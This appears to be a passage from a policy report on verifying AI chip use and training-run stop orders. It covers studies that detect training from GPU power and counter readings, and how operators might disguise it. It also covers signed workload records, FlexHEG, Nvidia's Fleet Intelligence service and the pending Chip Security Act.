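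| Study | Equipment | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% detected, or 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 100% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | 27% of windows detected, 87% of runs caught within a day |

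(The rows are not a ranking, because the studies tested different disguises and measured success differently.)

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Once a second, they read nine counters, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Reading these counters does not slow the chip down, but a more detailed profiling method they cite increased running time by at least 1,200 percent. They then trained a random forest, which combines the results of hundreds of decision trees, to identify whether each stretch of readings came from training.

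It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the readings from other work. If the errors were spread evenly, a data center with 100,000 chips and no training would have 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. The errors would probably be uneven, and a developer whose main inference service resembled training would have many more chips flagged. But an official looking for a frontier run could ignore scattered alarms and look for tens of thousands of chips flagged at the same time.

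Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training workloads and then retraining the classifier to catch them. It was right 92 percent of the time on average against disguises missing from its training data. It did worst against disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that ran on several chips. This is encouraging, but eight chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has. Rahman and Tajdari credit the high detection rate partly to traffic on the fast links between GPUs, but the counters they list cover only traffic between a GPU and its host computer.

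One argument is that there is a physical limit to disguising a chip's workload, because training takes three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of data. This difference would help a verifier who knew how much data the chips had processed, but the counters do not show that amount.

The bigger weakness is that the operator's own software reads the counters, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the operator cannot tamper with how the counters are read, that signatures on the readings prevent replay, and that a check at startup confirms nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

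An inspector's own probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available models and 25 other kinds of work in five-second samples. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which has no equivalent in inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly.

The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model, and mixed these updates with a lot of inference. A detection rule based on the dip raised detection to at least 98 percent. The tested disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. LoRA is an unlikely way to build a new frontier model, but a developer under a stop order might use it to keep improving an existing one.

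### Checking only for departures from declared work

Kimpson's method suits an order that prohibits training but lets a developer keep serving customers. He fitted his detector to recordings of a chip sitting idle and running prefill and decode, the two stages of inference. He gave it no examples of training and had it flag anything that differed from those recordings. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

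An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The detector raised an alarm almost all the time during non-AI calculations, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation but is not itself proof of a violation.

The method also depends on accurate reference recordings of the operator's normal work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. If the recordings leave out a type of normal work, the detector usually raises constant false alarms, which inspectors would at least notice. With references from one short session, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days, so inspectors would have to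 supervise several sessions before an emergency. Kimpson tested one small model, and a company serving dozens of models would need recordings of them all.

### Watching a whole building

A single meter on the building's supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they borrowed a method that physicists use to search for faint gravitational waves. Their program divides the readings into overlapping 16-second slices, measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency, and looks for a strong oscillation whose frequency changes only slowly. Each possible path through the slices gets a score:

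V = (S − λJ)/N

S is the sum, across slices, of how far the oscillation on the path exceeds the typical level in each slice, on a logarithmic scale. J is the number of frequency steps the path moves, λ is the penalty for each step, and N is the number of slices. The program reports training if the best score exceeds a threshold, set so that 1 percent of readings without the main training run would trigger a report.

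The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Readings every few minutes are good enough for billing but would miss the rhythm.

An operator can make the rhythm harder to detect by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version escaped detection for a whole day in 13 percent of simulated runs. It also made learning less efficient, so reaching the same result in tests on a small model took 93 percent more computation. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal without slowing training, and operators may install it anyway to protect the grid. A second meter between the storage and the chips would still pick up the signal.

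False alarms may be harder to deal with under a stop order. Kimpson and colleagues point out that servers that only process prompts, or that run a model over a large batch of documents, may show a similar rhythm. Both would be normal work for a developer that had complied. The researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility to test the method on, so the detection rates in the table are predictions.

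### Estimating the total computation

Suppose an official knows that a data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assumes that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds, they perform

100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

They would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A US executive order required developers to report training runs of that size or larger until its repeal in January 2025.

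Even an exact total would not identify the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of data. A day of computing in this example could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on about 12 trillion tokens.

The total does not show the purpose either. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the same chips could instead run the trillion-parameter model on about 3.5 trillion tokens for customers. The total also does not identify the user, because one developer with all 100,000 chips and a hundred companies renting 1,000 each would produce the same figure. If a developer obeyed a stop order and gave the freed chips to its customers, the total might not change.

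Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the better ones, so some of the chips in a training run are doing inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to distinguish as their computing patterns converge.

A power meter cannot supply an exact total anyway. A chip's power draw is

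P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ covers overheads such as idle power and cooling. The meter gives only P. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that r ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the format in which the chip stored numbers. A low reading could therefore mean a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

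In one test, researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. They calculated a worst case of 116 percent, which is possible because simpler number formats run faster than the format used to measure capacity. The worst case fell to 66 percent if the hidden work had to use the 16-bit format that they expect frontier training to need. It fell to about 6 percent only if inspectors could also rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make several assumptions about the hidden work. No method for verifying the clock speed is ready for use.

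They have not extended the calculation to a whole facility. But if the 41 percent applied to the example above, the operator could hide about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, as much as the official's entire estimate.

### Signed records of workloads

Other proposals would have developers prove what their chips did. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security on signed records of training, which extend attestation from the chip's firmware to the computation it runs. The processors use their built-in keys to sign a list of the software they load at the start and a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that the developer ran the software it claims.

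Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the processor shields code and data from the rest of the machine. In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. A frontier training run would need the protection to cover thousands of servers. For inference on one chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends planning for 15 to 25 percent more capacity when the protection is on.

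The simplest way to check a training run is to have an auditor read the company's code and training data, but this would expose the company's most valuable secrets. An automated checker could instead certify that the run met certain rules.

Compliance with a stop order is hard to verify, mainly because a developer can run other software without recording it. A valid record proves that certain work happened on certain chips. To show that no training happened, the developer would need an unbroken record from every chip it could use, including the supposedly idle ones.

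Zero-knowledge proofs are another way to keep the details private, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says these proofs require far too much computation for AI. They may also prove less than they seem to. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference with little computation.

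### Shavit's 2023 snapshot scheme

Yonadav Shavit tried to solve the problem of unrecorded work in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Under his plan, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the model's internal numbers) in memory, where inspectors could later retrieve it. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to explain the snapshots. Inspectors would match snapshots from a sample of chips to declared runs and repeat parts of the training to check that it produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock of unmonitored chips.

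Checking a random sample of chips is a practical way to detect large hidden runs. If a hidden run used a tenth of a company's chips, a random sample of 50 chips would include none of them only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

Snapshots could be particularly useful after an order to stop training, because weights change during training but not during inference. Comparing short codes computed from two snapshots would show whether the weights had changed, without revealing the weights. A change would not prove that training had continued, since the developer might have loaded another model.

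Current chips would need new firmware to take the snapshots, and a way to stop the owner from disabling it or deleting the snapshots. Inspectors would also struggle to repeat the training exactly, because chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time and the small differences build up. They would have to accept an approximate match without leaving room for a forged one. They would also need computers that both they and the developer trusted with the model and its data.

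Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem, and the 2026 classification experiments all cite Shavit's paper. The method for proving how a model was trained is much less mature. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists it as unsolved, and Kimpson and colleagues note that such protocols still depend on the operator's cooperation.

### FlexHEG

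Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a small independent computer to each AI chip to check locally whether the chip's use follows the rules. In Petrie and Aarne's design, this "guarantee processor" monitors the chip, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules are flexible because they could be updated, but only if enough of the parties named in advance approved.

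The processor might use data from the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, activity counters and power draw. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the processor, which might sit in a modified network card, so it would not need to rely on the chip's own reports. The processor could also repeat a small part of the chip's calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 similar processing units, and repeating one unit's calculations would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

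The device would then issue a signed certificate that the chip had followed the rule, without the model or data ever leaving the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the design is also meant to support claims that certain operations did not take place, which an official enforcing a stop order would need. Some versions could also block forbidden work, much like offline licensing, in which a chip needs regular permission to run.

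Current chips have some of the parts needed for these checks. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, and firmware updates might let some of them run the checks. But the chips lack an independent processor that outsiders can audit and an enclosure that can withstand tampering by a determined owner. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest US rating for physical protection, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Designers would have to adapt that protection to chips that produce much more heat.

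Petrie and Aarne hoped to see FlexHEG widely deployed by 2027. They estimated that new chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips in frontier development. Even if every manufacturer had started when the report came out in April 2025, this would not happen until around the beginning of 2029 at the earliest. Devices fitted to existing chips would be quicker to deploy but easier to detach.

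Researchers have built a prototype that measures power. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay, puts early funding for FlexHEG projects at about $4 million. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described FlexHEG as still at an early design stage. Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways to verify chip use that could be ready within about a year, and they proposed only checks of customers' businesses and cloud companies' records.

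### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reason to worry about instruments that monitor their chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals, and others in which they reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. A probe that inspectors installed to detect training might therefore help someone steal the model or spy on its users. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use monitoring hardware to watch people using chips legitimately.

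Rahman and Tajdari reply that their counters never read weights, training data or code. Detecting training also takes much less detail than most of these instruments can collect. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, and two readings a second are enough for a building's meter. A rule could require the instrument to discard the rest. But even coarse readings would show when a company started a big run, how many chips it used and whether it was having trouble, all of which would be valuable to competitors.

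FlexHEG's supporters would give the official a certificate instead of any readings. The official would then have to trust the device, and the owner would have to trust that it contained no hidden means of surveillance. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. O'Gara and colleagues also call for rules on who may see the information and what they may do with it. They think reliable monitoring might benefit chip companies, because governments could be more willing to allow sales to countries they do not fully trust.

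Within one country, a cloud provider that already has access to much of this information could act as an intermediary. Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival governments would all trust any one organization with such close access to their AI programs, so they want the checking to happen inside the hardware.

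## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the system now in use

Fleet Intelligence is a free service that Nvidia runs for companies that own, operate or rent its data-center GPUs. Nvidia first promoted it as a way to find overheating, faulty or underused chips, and now also presents it as a tool against smuggling. It is the only system of this kind from a chip vendor that is known to be operating at scale, so an official who needed information about chips this week would probably start with it.

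### What the customer installs and what it measures

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. Nvidia's *DEB Installation* lists the agent's requirements, including administrator rights, a suitable driver, a tool that reads the GPUs' sensors and another that collects attestation evidence. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent should use less than 500 MB of memory and 1 percent of the server's processor time, so customers have little performance reason to refuse it.

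The customer then enrolls the agent using a token, a temporary credential from Nvidia's website. Nvidia's *Inventory* says the server should appear in the customer's online account within about five minutes.

The agent records each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory use. It also monitors errors and the links between GPUs and between servers. It lists the hardware and software in each machine, including GPU serial numbers. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its condition, and has published the agent's code so that customers can check this.

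Inventories can contain innocent mistakes. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention a bug, since fixed, that produced duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell product. An investigator who found the same serial number on two chips might well have suspected fraud.

The readings pass from the GPU through its driver and the sensor tool to the agent, which can send them to Nvidia. These steps all run on a computer the customer controls. Nvidia's *Architecture* lists sending data to a remote server as optional, since the agent can also save it to a file or send it to the customer's monitoring system.

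### How often it reports and who holds the data

Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default intervals and the limits within which customers can change them.

| Report | Default interval | Shortest interval | Can the customer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, such as power and utilization | 1 minute | 1 second | Yes |
| Inventory | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes | Yes |

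Customers can also leave out particular measurements. One of Nvidia's own sample configurations omits the detailed profiling data.

Enrolled servers send their data to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where customers can see their fleets. Customers decide how long the service keeps the records, and the default is 365 days, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A year of records could help an official learn what the chips had been doing before a stop order, unless the customer had chosen a shorter period.

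Customers can download an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. BIS could use the signature to confirm that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody had edited it. The signature would not show that the customer had enrolled all its servers or that the agents had sent accurate data.

Since version 1.6, customers have also been able to retrieve all their Fleet Intelligence data through a programming interface, using access keys with different levels of permission. A cooperative company could probably use this interface to give a government a live view of its data without building anything new, but Nvidia has not announced such an arrangement.

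### Which chips can prove their identity

Fleet Intelligence can monitor data-center GPUs from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, through Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. It supports attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 can produce signed evidence for confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence does not use that evidence when it monitors them.

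In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was looking at options for the older chips (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Reuters via Free Malaysia Today, 2025). When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, it still limited attestation to Blackwell and Rubin.

On the newer chips, attestation gives good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the report. For an H100, an official would have to rely on what the customer's software reported about the chip's identity. This gap is significant because H100s and H200s can still train large models and may have changed hands several times by now.

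Even on a Blackwell chip, the signature covers only the firmware measurements. Nvidia describes no equivalent protection for the power and utilization readings, which an official would need to judge whether a run had stopped.

### How it infers location

Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their products are, but it does not explain how in the agent's configuration, usage or architecture pages. The best account comes from the official who spoke to Reuters. The software would measure the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and estimate a chip's location with accuracy "on par with what other internet-based services can provide". An estimate of that kind could identify the right city or only the right country.

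A year later, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also described a system based on delay, combined with telemetry and unspecified "other technical measurements". EconoTimes gave no source for this.

An official would need to know whether Nvidia times a signature that only the GPU can produce or just the server's internet connection. The agent stores the address of an Nvidia server that supplies one-time random numbers, presumably for attestation. Nvidia could use these numbers in a timed challenge, but its documentation does not describe one. The published code may not show which method Nvidia uses either, because Nvidia could calculate the location on its own servers.

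The service also contains a much simpler kind of location information, the "compute zone", which the user guide describes as a group of machines in similar places, such as one data center, state or country. The customer supplies the zone when enrolling each server, so a zone of "Johor" may show only what the customer entered.

Nvidia's release notes list one location field for compute zones and another that appears to be for individual machines, but don't explain how the service fills in either. Before relying on a Fleet Intelligence report, an official should ask Nvidia whether each location in it is a measurement or a label.

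### Whether the customer can remove it

Customers can uninstall the agent by following the instructions in Nvidia's documentation. They can also unenroll it without uninstalling it, and it then sends Nvidia nothing until they enroll it again. Nvidia wrote these instructions for a voluntary service and has not said whether it will change the software for companies that must use it.

Removing the agent would show up in the portal, which lists when each agent last checked in and, since version 1.8, what percentage of a customer's machines were online over the previous ten days. If 5,000 servers stopped reporting in one afternoon, anyone with access to the account could see that, but not why.

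Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a training run. Nvidia told Reuters that the telemetry is read-only, that the service cannot control the customer's machines, and that its GPUs have no kill switch.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025) described plans by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, for legislation to verify the location of AI chips after their sale. Foster has said that Nvidia privately called such tracking feasible. Outsiders would find that claim hard to check, but Nvidia later provided better evidence by building a location feature, which it had demonstrated privately by December 2025.

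Nvidia published details the day after Reuters revealed the software's existence. It described an optional service that customers install to keep GPUs running efficiently, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia had reason to be cautious, because American calls for location verification had already led China's cybersecurity regulator to question the company about possible backdoors in its chips.

Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, November 6, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. A company could still decline, but it would give up partner status.

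On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

Some companies may welcome the requirement if it makes chips easier to get. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts in Illinois, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if that helped it win approval for GPUs. He was less happy about the government's new export rules, which he said put honest, already vetted customers in Malaysia through another layer of compliance.

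Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say in its announcement when the requirement would start, which GPU generations it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused. EconoTimes reported that the requirement was already in force, but Nvidia wrote only that it "will require" the tool.

If the requirement covers Hopper chips, many of the new reports will lack attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity. If it excludes them, a neocloud could have a large H100 cluster that never appears in the system. Nvidia also did not say whether neoclouds must enroll chips they already own or only new purchases.

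It is also unclear whether BIS will receive any data outside audits. Audits may be enough for export enforcement, since an inspector can ask for a report and compare it with sales records. But during a stop order, the government would need new readings every few minutes, with the legal and technical arrangements for getting them already in place.

### How much of the world's fleet it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the number is growing. According to Voltgrid News, no outside party has checked the figure, and Nvidia did not publish its installed base for comparison.

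Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips was equivalent to 663,000 H100s, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of around 22 million H100-equivalents. If we generously assume that each GPU in Fleet Intelligence is equivalent to two and a half H100s, 100,000 of them would come to 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1 percent of the total.

The total includes other companies' chips, so the service must cover a larger share of Nvidia's own installed base. If Nvidia made only half of the world's computing power, that share would be a little over 2 percent. These numbers are crude, but the true coverage would have to be many times higher than this estimate before an official could treat the system as a census.

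Fleet Intelligence's coverage also looks small in other comparisons. Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. Epoch's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the number Fleet Intelligence covers.

The covered chips are probably not a representative sample either. Until late 2026, companies joined because they wanted help managing their GPUs, and a company hiding diverted chips had good reason not to join. The new requirement should bring in some less willing companies, including firms in Megaspeed's line of business. It will do little about servers that smugglers re-export before anyone switches them on.

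### Nvidia's other compliance changes and Huang's testimony

Nvidia announced the requirement while Congress was investigating its sales to Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's personal relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. On November 17, Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The company has also created a chief compliance officer position that will report to Huang and the board. It was still considering outside candidates for the job at the end of November. Nvidia's chief security officer and a new vice president who leads a national security team will now report directly to Huang.

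Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide. It asked Congress to give those rules a firmer basis in law, but did not ask it to do the same for location tracking when it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement.

Huang answered questions from House lawmakers in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, according to Mollman, and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) included one sentence on Fleet Intelligence, saying that Nvidia had developed and deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that he had come to recognize "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government. He did not discuss the tool's accuracy or coverage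 in the statement, or whether the law should require such tools.

In the opening statement that Hendrix published, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Fleet Intelligence does not settle that concern. Nvidia designs the chips, runs the servers that check them, signs the reports and earns money from the customers it is checking, so an official who distrusted what it said about a sale would have no obvious reason to trust its reports of where the chips went.

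### What it could tell an official today

Suppose the government orders a leading American developer to stop a training run. If the developer was using its own data centers or those of an American cloud company, the November requirement would not apply, because it covers only neoclouds outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence would then give officials no information unless the developer or its cloud company had enrolled voluntarily.

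If the developer had enrolled every server and kept the default settings, the service's strongest point would be how recent its readings are. The portal would show when each server last checked in, and the power and utilization figures would usually be a minute or so old. The latest attestation might be from the previous day, but the customer can run a new check on demand.

The service could also partly show what the chips were doing. If the order required a complete shutdown, the official could watch utilization and power fall across the fleet within minutes. If the order let the developer keep serving customers, the official would have to distinguish training from other work, and Nvidia does not advertise a way to do that. Customers can set Fleet Intelligence to report once a second, as often as Rahman and Tajdari took their readings, but the default of once a minute would be too infrequent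 to show the rhythm of training steps.

The official would get a location estimate of unknown accuracy and a location label supplied by the customer. That might be enough to match a group of servers to a known building, but not to find an unknown one. The count would be accurate for enrolled servers but would omit the rest, so it could fall as far short as Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites did.

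The service is less useful for finding out who controls the chips. An account shows which company enrolled a server, and some features distinguish a cloud provider from its tenants. But a tenant may be renting chips for someone else, and the telemetry would not identify who started a training run.

How much the official could trust this information would depend mostly on the developer, because the power and utilization readings come from the developer's own servers. A developer that wanted to prove it had complied could use Fleet Intelligence to supply supporting evidence quickly and cheaply. But if the developer wanted to continue in secret, the official would need readings from equipment the developer did not control.

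## What the Chip Security Act would require, and the case for and against it

The Chip Security Act would make checks on exported AI chips a legal duty instead of a condition that Nvidia sets for some of its customers. Under the version a House committee approved in March 2026, periodic visits by an auditor could satisfy the requirement, so the chip might never send a signal. As of December 5, 2026, the bill is not law. Congressional leaders plan to include it in the annual defense bill but have not published the final text.

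### How audits became an alternative to signals

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 1705 in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster led the companion bill in the House, H.R. 3447. The House text, which Huizenga's office published as *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. But exporters would have had to ship chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that verified their location, which suggested something in or attached to the chip.

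A draft substitute of July 15, 2025, *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and added examples of what Commerce could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certificates from a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if Commerce finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
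- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The committee text of March 26, 2026 still accepts audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short essay by an AI safety campaigner who disclaims any legal expertise, reads it as requiring just one of about four options, with Commerce choosing which. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, understood it in much the same way. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. (A legal attestation is a company's formal statement, not a chip's signature.)

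The May 2025 wording required the mechanism to verify a chip's location. The committee text also narrows this requirement, so that the mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", as far as is practicable and with techniques feasible at the time of enactment. A yearly inventory could meet that requirement. It would include chips that are switched off, which pings cannot reach, but it would not show officials where the chips were a week later.

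Company certificates make sense for export enforcement, because a large American cloud company has little to gain from selling its chips to smugglers. They would be less reliable if the government had ordered that same company to stop training, because the company issuing the certificate would be the one under investigation.

The 2025 texts define covered products by export-control category, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. These categories depend largely on performance, so they can include powerful gaming cards. The July draft would let Commerce limit the duties to products marketed for AI data centers.

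Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require license holders to supply the information. It could serve as the registry that ping-based verification needs. The record is optional in both the July draft and the committee text. Rehman wants it to be mandatory, partly because it could help governments verify a future treaty on AI.

The July draft appears to remove two required study topics that are particularly relevant to a stop order. The earlier wording required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what chips are doing, and ways to alter how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce could still study both under a general clause covering any other suitable method, but it would not have to.

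The same draft says that nothing in the act should be read as directing Commerce to mandate location verification in hardware or to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning. Such mechanisms include kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which restricts a chip to a permitted area. This clause is weaker than a ban because it limits only what the act orders and leaves Commerce's powers under other laws unchanged. But if the final bill keeps it, supporters of offline licensing, in which chips need regular permission to keep running, could not claim that Congress had asked for such licensing.

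### The latest date for each duty

The table compares the latest dates under the original and committee texts, assuming the president signs the bill on December 31, 2026.

| Duty | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism for exported chips | June 29, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |
| Commerce requires reports of suspected diversion or tampering | June 29, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |
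| Commerce finishes its assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2028 |
| Commerce requires any stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | December 31, 2029 | December 31, 2030, but only if it chooses to |

The July 2025 draft extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year, and the committee kept the longer period. The two years in the last row run from the day Commerce finishes its assessment, so a late assessment would push that date back. The committee also changed "shall" to "may", so Commerce could conclude that a stronger mechanism was appropriate and still not require it.

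Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025. At that rate, they would move roughly 140,000 more during the extra six months before the first requirement begins. The act would not have stopped all of them, and the rate may have changed since 2025, but 140,000 is more than the whole fleet Nvidia says it monitors today.

Commerce can act before these dates, which are only deadlines. Rehman thinks it is probably too late to change them in the bill and suggests pressing the department to act sooner.

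The committee improved the reporting duty. Under the 2025 texts, a license holder would have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with, so a license holder that never checked would have nothing to report. The committee text would require a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, which would include a chip that stops responding without explanation.

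The report might still arrive late. Companies would get a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, and Commerce would have to decide how long that is. If the mechanism were an annual audit, a chip could be missing for most of a year before anyone found a failure to report.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 on March 26, 2026. The committee recorded the vote as 42–0, though Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published that evening, described a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had announced the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent.

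The Chip Security Act's sponsors had already tried to attach it to the previous year's defense bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), but the act did not become law. Attaching it to a defense bill is attractive because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

In July 2026 the Chip Security Act was due to go into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, a package of changes jointly proposed by the defense bill's leaders. A news report reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, called this a big win for supporters of tighter controls on China. It also said that Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. The administration had not taken a public position on the chip measures.

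By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a Senate version that had come only from the Armed Services Committee. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the chip measures in the combined bill. The last lawmaker whose consent they needed was Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, who gave it on December 3, shortly before Jensen Huang testified. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signaled support.

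On December 4, Faisal relayed a Bloomberg report that leaders expected to release the whole package as soon as that week. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it. For now, the committee text is the best guide to what the act would require, but negotiators may have changed it. They have already softened another measure in the package, the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

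The third measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, a problem that tracking the hardware does not solve.

### Why a training run in the United States falls outside the act

The Chip Security Act's duties apply when somebody exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A company that installs 100,000 chips in Texas does none of these, even if the chips were made in Taiwan, because bringing them to Texas is an import. If the government ordered that company to stop a training run, the Act would give officials no information about where the chips were or how the company was using them.

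Many chips abroad would also fall outside the requirement, at least at first. The committee text covers products exported or transferred after the requirement takes effect, so a cluster already running in Johor would not need a security mechanism unless its chips were sold or moved. Under the latest dates in the table, this would exempt everything shipped before the end of 2027.

The act would not require telemetry, so officials might learn little about how even a covered chip in a foreign data center is used. If an American developer rented the chip for a forbidden training run, it could still pass every check, because it would be at its approved site and nobody would have diverted it.

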